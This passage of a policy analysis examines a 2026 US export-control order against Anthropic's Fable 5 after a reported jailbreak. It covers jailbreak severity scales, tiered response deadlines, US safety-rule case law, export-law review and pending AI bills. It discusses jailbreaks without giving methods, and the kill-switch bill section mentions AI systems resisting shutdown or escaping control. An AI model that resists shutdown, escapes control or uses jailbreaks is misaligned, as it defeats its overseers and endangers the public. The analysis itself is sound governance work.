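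In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. Governments should find the approach easier to take seriously now that it has the Forum's backing and is no longer one company's answer to its own dispute, though the scale is still written by the companies whose products it will grade.

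### Whether a developers' scale can bind a government

Software security offers a fairly encouraging precedent. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS, a private scale for rating the severity of software flaws. No law obliges anyone to use it, but in 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made it binding on federal agencies by ordering them to fix flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days if they had a critical CVSS rating and within 30 if they had a high one.

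Until a government does something similar with a jailbreak scale, a CJS-0 rating is only an argument a developer can make to officials. Adopting a scale would restrict officials as well as developers. If the Commerce Department had committed to one before June, it would have had to say what level Amazon's finding reached and why, and Anthropic could have disputed a specific score.

Governments have good reasons not to adopt the draft as it stands. Developers want low scores, and their record on judging severity is mixed. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but, even with a group that established, they dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to make repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. The rule against lowering a final score protects less than it seems to, because the developer may already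 have decided that capability gain is zero. An independent body should at least assess capability gain.

The scale also fits some attackers better than others. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores 0 for discoverability, which makes sense for criminals who copy prompts from a website. But Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence, and an intelligence service can employ specialists for months. An assessor judging that threat should give little weight to discoverability and ease of weaponization, and a great deal to capability gain for experts. Officials may also know from secret sources what tools such a service already has, so they could honestly score capability gain differently from the developer.

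*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government write the scale from the start. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. These levels would grade models, whereas the CJS scale grades jailbreaks. A government could use both, setting stricter deadlines for the same jailbreak on a more hazardous model. Officials said in June that they wanted roughly this.

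### What each level should trigger

A score is of little use until people know what they must do in response to it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS, which rates the severity of software flaws, and in two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a number. Security teams needed both because they could not work out from severity ratings alone which of thousands of flaws to fix first.

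Anthropic has so far made a specific promise only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. In such a case, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The bar for this promise is very high, since by then the damage is under way. Officials and developers are likely to disagree mostly about jailbreaks in the middle of the severity scale.

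CNAS suggests a ladder of responses that runs from patching the jailbreak, through broader corrections to the safeguards and limiting access to verified users, to cutting off public access. Combined with Anthropic's levels, and with deadlines invented here for illustration, it might look like this:

| Level | What the developer does | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Records the finding and tests the technique on harder tasks | Nothing |
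| CJS-1 | Fixes it in a routine update | Receives a summary later |
| CJS-2 | Fixes it within 30 days | Can test the fix |
| CJS-3 | Blocks the whole subject within days, except for verified users, until a precise fix is ready | Tests the fix and warns operators of likely targets |
| CJS-4 | Blocks the subject at once, and withdraws the model if the block fails | Can order withdrawal, and helps to protect likely targets |

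The broad temporary block at CJS-3 matters most for a case like Fable 5's. It would produce many false positives, but programmers, writers and most other users would keep the model while Anthropic built something better. The schedule would also prevent officials from taking a whole model offline over a CJS-1 finding and Anthropic from leaving a CJS-3 jailbreak open while it disputed the score.

Levels would also have to change over time. A confidential jailbreak with a discoverability score of 0 can later appear on a public forum, and a rival's release can match an ability that only one model had. A developer should rescore each unfixed jailbreak whenever the technique leaks or a comparable model comes out. A rule could let a leak shorten the repair deadline but not let a competitor's release extend it, to keep developers from using those releases as an excuse for delay.

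## What makes a safety requirement overbroad in law

A company that objects to a severity rating, or to what the rating triggers, may end up arguing in court that the requirement is overbroad, meaning that it covers more conduct or people, or demands more certainty, than its purpose needs. American law has no single test for this, and "overbreadth" in free-speech cases is a narrower technical doctrine. Judges have worked out most of the principles in disputes over workplace poisons, food additives and building materials. Each ruling interprets a particular statute, so none governed the June 2026 order on Fable 5, but they are still the best guide to when a court considers a safety rule excessive.

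### A significant risk comes first

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It was following its general policy on carcinogens, which assumed that no exposure is safe and set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage without ruin. OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukaemia.

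In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on workplace benzene exposure. The law required OSHA to make workplaces safe, but Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since driving a car carries risk and few people would call it unsafe. Before considering what an industry could feasibly do, OSHA had to find that a significant risk existed and that a change in practices could eliminate or lessen it. OSHA had the burden of proof, but it had expected companies to prove that some level of exposure was safe.

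Stevens left it to OSHA to decide what counts as significant, but gave two examples. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. Industry witnesses put the benzene risk at no more than two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is about 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is much closer to the petrol example. OSHA might have won with that figure, but had refused to rely on it. In 1987 OSHA readopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with its own estimate of the risk, and that limit is still in force. The original rule failed because OSHA hadn't justified it, not because the limit was too strict.

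Only four of the nine justices joined the passage of the 1980 ruling that requires a significant risk, and only three joined the passage on the burden of proof. Justice Powell would also have required OSHA to show that the costs bore a reasonable relationship to the benefits. Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had given OSHA so little guidance that part of the law was unconstitutional. But a majority of the Court accepted the significant-risk requirement a year later, and it is now settled law.

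A legislature can still require zero risk if it does so clearly. The Delaney Clause did this for food additives that cause cancer, and Congress passed a matching clause for colourings in 1960. Regulators later approved two dyes because the danger was trivial, with the higher of the two lifetime cancer risks at 1 in 9 million. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against the regulators because Congress had made no exception for trivial risks. For pesticide residues, a 1996 law replaced the ban with a standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which lets regulators accept a negligible risk.

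Within constitutional limits, Congress could probably require that no jailbreak ever succeed. But an official who inferred such a rule from a general duty to protect national security would be in much the same position as OSHA was when it regulated benzene.

### What counts as feasible

A year after the benzene ruling, the Supreme Court considered a limit on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis, or "brown lung". This time OSHA had good figures. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about 1 in 12, had the most disabling form. One study found that at 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, a quarter of workers had at least the mildest form, and that the share would fall to 12.7% at 200, the strictest of the new limits.

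In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the industry argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the benefits of its standard and the cost of compliance, which OSHA estimated at $656.5 million. The Supreme Court disagreed. The statute required OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible", and feasible means "capable of being done". Congress had therefore already weighed costs against benefits, and had put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. If a cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms but the industry could achieve 500, OSHA had to choose 500.

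A feasibility rule is stricter than the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a developer omit a safeguard that costs a hundred times what it saves. A large developer under a feasibility rule would have to pay for that safeguard if the risk counted as significant. A feasibility rule still leaves residual risk. Even at the strictest cotton dust limit, OSHA expected about one worker in eight to develop at least mild byssinosis.

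The federal appeals court in Washington set out a fuller test in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980). The case concerned an OSHA rule that cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50 and gave primary smelters ten years to comply. To prove the limit technically feasible, OSHA had to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could meet it in most of its operations. The equipment didn't have to exist yet. OSHA could require results that only the most advanced plants had achieved, and only some of the time, and it could force an industry to develop new technology.

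To judge economic feasibility, the court looked at the industry as a whole. A rule could ruin some marginal firms as long as it was unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. The court upheld the limit for smelters and battery makers but sent the rule back for dozens of other industries because OSHA hadn't shown that they could comply.

Courts don't treat a limit as feasible just because a company could meet it by closing down. In the cotton dust case, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that Congress had not meant to protect employees "by putting their employers out of business". This weakens the argument that a ban on jailbreaks is achievable because a developer can always withdraw its model. A government may have good reasons to order a withdrawal, but it has to defend that order as a ban, not as a safety standard that the developer failed to meet.

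### Lighter measures, reach and clarity

In 1989, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all products containing asbestos. The Toxic Substances Control Act let the EPA act against unreasonable risks, but required it to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the EPA had compared the ban only with doing nothing, without working out what intermediate measures would cost or how many lives they would save.

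The court also faulted EPA for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might work less well. The cost was also very high for some products, such as asbestos pipe, where EPA expected the ban to save three lives at $43 million to $76 million each.

The least-burdensome requirement was probably too demanding, since it defeated ten years of work on asbestos, a notorious carcinogen. In 2016 Congress removed the requirement and told EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though not when choosing how to address it. In 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so a strict least-burdensome test could keep any rule about safeguards from taking effect before the models it was written for were obsolete.

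In the cotton dust case, the Supreme Court suggested that OSHA might not be allowed to require five respirators if one protected a worker equally well. OSHA's rule also guaranteed the wages of workers who moved to another job because they could not wear a respirator. The Court set aside that guarantee because OSHA had not explained how it served health and safety. The guarantee might have been fair policy, but it went beyond the purpose OSHA had given for the rule.

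European Union law applies a similar principle, proportionality, to public authorities in general. A measure must be suitable for its aim, no more onerous than necessary, and not out of proportion to what it achieves. Judges give authorities wide discretion on complex questions. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a precautionary ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the science was unsettled. The court also said that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or aim for zero risk.

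A company has to be able to tell what a rule requires. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside a regulator's findings against broadcasters over brief nudity and swearing, because the regulator had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts.

### The demands on Fable 5

These rulings suggest five questions about any required safeguard. Is the risk significant? Can the industry meet the requirement? Would a less burdensome measure work as well? Does the requirement's scope match its purpose? Can a firm tell what it must do to comply? Officials and reporters described the June demand in several ways, and the answers depend heavily on which description is used.

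| Version of the demand | Significant risk? | Achievable? | Lighter measure? | Reach fits purpose? | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails that nobody can bypass | Not for every jailbreak | No | Yes | No | Yes, but nobody can prove compliance |
| Fix the reported jailbreak or withdraw, within 90 minutes | Disputed | Only by withdrawing | Yes, a longer deadline | Yes | No, if officials gave no details |
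| Fix the reported jailbreak within weeks | Disputed | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Stay offline until government systems are stronger | Possibly | Yes | Yes, access for approved users | Partly | Not without an end date |
| An "attitude fix" | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Test for jailbreaks, report them and repair them | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Mostly |
| No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Possibly | Only by withdrawing | Probably | No | Yes, but not how to get it lifted |

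A requirement that guardrails be impossible to bypass would fare poorly under these rulings. It repeats OSHA's mistake with benzene by treating every jailbreak as dangerous enough to act on, including one that unlocks only a harmless biology answer. It also requires absolute safety, which the Supreme Court called "an impossible standard" in the cotton dust case. Even the ruling on lead exposure, which lets a regulator force new technology, requires a reasonable possibility that the typical firm will meet the standard. No frontier developer has built guardrails that nobody can bypass or given a date by which it might.

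A court could uphold a high standard that stops short of perfection. Under the lead ruling, a regulator may require a whole industry to match its best performers. In FAR.AI's tests, those were Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer of Grok 4.5, which did far worse, could ask for time but could hardly call the standard infeasible. Its lost profits wouldn't be a defence either, since the test concerns the industry as a whole. Anthropic's warning that a recall standard would halt releases by every developer did address the whole industry, as this test requires, but it was probably overstated.

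An order to fix the reported jailbreak within a few weeks looks reasonable on every question except the first, which is whether the jailbreak posed a significant risk that a fix would reduce. By its own measure, Anthropic fixed it in 18 days. But if Kimi K2.7 and several other models could do the same work, blocking it on Fable 5 did very little to reduce the danger. Officials would need evidence that the technique unlocked abilities that other models lacked. They may have had such evidence, but they haven't published it.

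Keeping the model offline until the government had strengthened its own systems is easier to defend than it first appears. The danger comes from Mythos-level hacking ability in general, Anthropic's own warnings were evidence of it, and the restriction would end once those systems were strengthened. A court would probably ask why officials could not let approved defenders keep access in the meantime, as they later did with Mythos 5.

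The ban on foreign nationals has the worst mismatch between reach and purpose. The stated fear was foreign military intelligence, yet the ban covered a Canadian programmer and Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the ban would also have left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the ban could also reach American companies whose internal tools or automated agents passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

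The government could answer that spies lie about where they live, so a ban limited to users in China and Russia would be easy to evade. It could add that an emergency measure can justifiably be cruder than a permanent rule. Both arguments have some force for a restriction lasting a few days, but less for one that applied "until further notice". Congress has also been wary of emergency shutdowns elsewhere, refusing to let the Secretary of Labor close a dangerous plant without a court's approval, even when the danger was imminent.

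### The export powers behind the order

Workplace and chemical safety law gave the government no power over Fable 5, so it used export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter, including a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

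The other is a regulation from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence in certain countries will use the item. The notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the government doesn't normally publish it. The bureau reviews licence applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic's right to apply for one was of little use.

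Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Their use in June was new because it restricted access to an AI model by every foreign national in the world.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework "facially plausible". A model's weights fit the definition of controlled technology fairly well, and giving them to a foreign employee in California would count as an export. The model's answers might also be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use something export rules already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. The statute is also broad, since the U.S. Code requires the president to prohibit unauthorised transfers of technology to foreign persons inside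 or outside the country, whatever the nature of the transaction. Mayer Brown, which is otherwise doubtful about the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

The weak point is that ordinary users never receive the weights; they send a prompt and get an answer. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

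Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could respond that access to a model amounts to releasing its technology, since a user can train a copy on enough of the model's answers, a process called distillation. But under Commerce's rules, merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

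The order's worldwide reach is harder still to reconcile with a regulation about the military intelligence services of ten countries. Congress also set principles for all export controls in the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, and they resemble the courts' tests for safety rules. Under these principles, the government should use controls "only to the extent necessary", after fully considering their effect on the economy. It should tailor them to serious threats and make the system transparent and predictable. In the same section, Congress warned that American controls work less well on items that are widely available abroad, which is relevant if a Chinese model could find the same flaws.

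The process was also unusual. The power over emerging technologies depends on a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify them, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same abilities and what criteria would lead Commerce to lift the order. Kessler later answered that the rules required no formal review by other agencies. That may be right for the military-intelligence regulation, but it is a weaker answer for the emerging-technology power.

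Some critics suspected that the June order was improperly motivated as well as poorly tailored. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), which is mainly about the Pentagon's actions, calls the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. Officials justified singling out one company by saying that only Mythos-class models had crossed a dangerous line, which would be a legitimate reason if the evidence supported it.

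On the arguments so far, the government had a good claim to control the models' weights and a weak claim to control every foreigner's conversations with Fable 5. An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would have done almost nothing about the jailbreak, because people can use the jailbreak without having the weights.

### Why a court might never decide

In the benzene case, companies could argue in court that OSHA had made no proper finding. Export law largely prevents such challenges. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, with exceptions that concern penalty proceedings. The exemption covers the duty to consult the public before making a rule, as well as sections 701 to 706, under which people can sue an agency and a court can strike down a decision as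 arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The strongest objections to the order's breadth would normally depend on those sections.

Courts can probably still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their legal powers. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a similar exemption in an older export law partly because both kinds of claim remained available. But claims that officials exceeded their powers rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that an agency must have acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute, so a debatable reading of the word "export" may not be enough. In 2024, the Court ruled that judges do not have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, but it based that ruling on section 706, one of the sections that export law sets aside.

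Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a licensing system for AI models would probably need new legislation, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it takes on a question of great economic and political importance. This argument against the June order is promising, but courts have often been more willing to find broad powers in national security statutes.

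A free-speech claim is possible too. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won a ruling that export licensing of his encryption software restrained his speech, but the litigation never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing of access to AI models if it comes with procedural safeguards for developers, but the June letter had few such safeguards.

The strongest constitutional claim may be about procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up wind farms near a US Navy site on national security grounds. The appeals court could not review the president's judgement of the risk, but it held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. If officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details, Anthropic could have made a similar complaint. If it had won, it would have received an explanation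 and a chance to respond, but it might not have got its models back.

Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about foreign threats, partly because they can't easily check secret evidence. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. But the government's motive can still matter. A month earlier, a court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

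Somebody also has to sue, and Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, did so on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded three statutes, including the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption in section 4821 is an obvious obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. Legion could reply that the exemption doesn't apply because an order outside the export statute isn't a function under it. That again depends on whether access is an export. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

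The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the government a good argument that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce might reimpose them, since Lutnick had expressly kept the right to change the licence requirements.

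Anthropic never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that other companies may also find negotiation faster and more effective than litigation. That is sensible advice for a company losing access to its market. Defying the order risked criminal penalties, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. If an agency can impose a restriction in an afternoon and withdraw it before a hearing, it may never have to defend the restriction's breadth to a judge.

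## How AI laws and bills word the duty to reduce risk

When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, no federal statute limited the risk an AI model may pose. Several laws and bills now try to set such a limit. They differ mainly in a few words, such as "acceptable", "feasible" and "unreasonable", which determine whether a developer must add a safeguard and whether the developer can object that it is impossible or too expensive.

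### The European Union

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, and add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". A provider can argue that further reduction isn't feasible, but the system still fails this test if the residual risk is too high.

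The feasibility clause doesn't mention cost. Read literally, it could require the $5 million safeguard in the invented case even at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, where it would cost a hundred times what it saves. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and a provider would use that word to argue that cost matters.

Fable 5 falls mainly under separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't specify how far they must reduce them. A Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail. A developer that follows it defines measurable tiers of risk, based mostly on what a model can do, and explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks meet its criteria with a safety margin. This margin is an allowance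 for error, not the band of harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose. For example, a developer might accept a risk if attackers would need 100 hours to get past the safeguards. If it thinks real attackers may work twice as fast as its testers, the testers should need at least 200 hours.

The Code also calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks, a standard that allows some jailbreaks to succeed. A developer cannot use cost to justify releasing a model that fails the criteria. But the developer writes the criteria, so it can make them lenient enough for its model to pass.

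LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Code is formally voluntary, but that the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused and must show in another way that it meets the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaches of Article 9 carry fines on the same scale, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

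### California and New York

California nearly adopted a much stricter rule in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

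When a law requires "reasonable" care, cost is a partial defence for leaving out a safeguard. American courts often judge care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. On that approach, as under ALARP, the developer in the invented case would need the safeguard if the yearly chance of the harm were 1 in 100, but not if it were 1 in 100,000.

The bill's enforcement was weaker than its wording. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but they mostly applied only after the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Earlier versions gave the state more power to act in advance. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a call for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" from a letter attributed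 to Anthropic, though one commenter asked for evidence that the letter was genuine. The legislature partly adopted this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models based on their cost and size instead of how people use them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition probably explains why OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has much lower thresholds than its Preparedness Framework.

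Under SB 53, a developer has little need to argue that a safeguard is too costly or infeasible, because it chooses its own commitments. This can penalise developers that promise more. If one company promises to repair serious jailbreaks within two days and takes three, it has broken the law, while a competitor that promised no deadline has not. In response to a related worry, Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that without a legal duty to disclose, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

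The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine matters less than the publicity and the risk of further lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced this ban with duties close to California's and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

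*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that in the states it examined, the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law resemble what the industry already does. Illinois went slightly further with SB 315. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, its main distinguishing feature is a requirement for independent audits.

### The bills in Congress

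Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, eight days before the order against Fable 5. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, the draft would require reports from developers with over $500 million in revenue, require independent verification, and block state frontier safety laws for three years. ArcaMax adds that fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's.

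In July, the two turned one part of the draft into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unlike the state laws, it defines an acceptable level of safety. Safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers against this standard and report at least every six months. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved fell short of the standard. The maximum fine for a developer that breaks these rules would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

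A test that compares total benefits with total risk can pass a useful model even if its developer left out cheap and effective protection. Suppose the model in the invented case brings the public $1 billion of benefits a year. At a yearly chance of 1 in 100, the expected loss from the $10 billion catastrophe is $100 million a year, a tenth of the benefits, so the model passes without any further safeguard. It would fail only if the yearly chance reached 1 in 10. Yet the $5 million safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected losses. Adding a duty to adopt every reasonably practicable safeguard would close this gap.

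The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called the threshold an acceptable starting point, but warned that it might miss some powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, covering those models would require a new law.

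A separate part of the bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so a model could present an imminent risk even if nobody expects a disaster soon. The Secretary doesn't have to find that the risk outweighs the benefits, and could therefore suspend a model that had passed its verifier's assessment.

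The procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June. An order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", the conditions for lifting the order, and any repair that would be enough. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, or up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

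But a provisional order could last up to 45 days, and during that time courts could hear only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill officials could impose the same controls again and lift them before any judge had looked at the evidence, though they would have to give reasons.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another order like June's, because Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Officials who relied on that reason could argue that export controls were still available.

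It is unclear whether Anthropic's comparison with other models would count under the bill. A catastrophic risk involving a cyber weapon requires assistance "that is not publicly available", and Anthropic could argue that Kimi K2.7 made the same assistance public. But the bill excludes information from the definition only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to another one. That rule would sensibly stop two companies from each pointing to the other, but the drafters should make the two clauses agree.

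The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Covered incidents include a system resisting shutdown, escaping control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend.

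*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the power covers systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower, because the power applies only after an incident, and events during structured testing don't count. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak in a test, so this power would not have covered it. Because orders must be proportionate, a company has some room to argue that one is too burdensome, but an appeal doesn't suspend the order, and defying it could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

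None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act was in a House committee as of September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Bills lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Either could return, because both have sponsors from each party and Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, want to regulate AI. The June executive order on vetting models and the September White House accord are voluntary and create no legal duty to reduce risk.

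### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to have a model blocked, and it would need a federal court to agree.

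TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocks the threshold, joking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. The objection is weak because any threshold has cases just below it, and California's law and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures as the draft. The draft differs from them more in what officials would have to prove and to whom.

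Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, gives the critics' main case. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Listing only the harms of blocking gives the case against blocking an advantage, though the omission may matter less than it seems, since the judge would already have heard evidence of a possible mass-casualty event.

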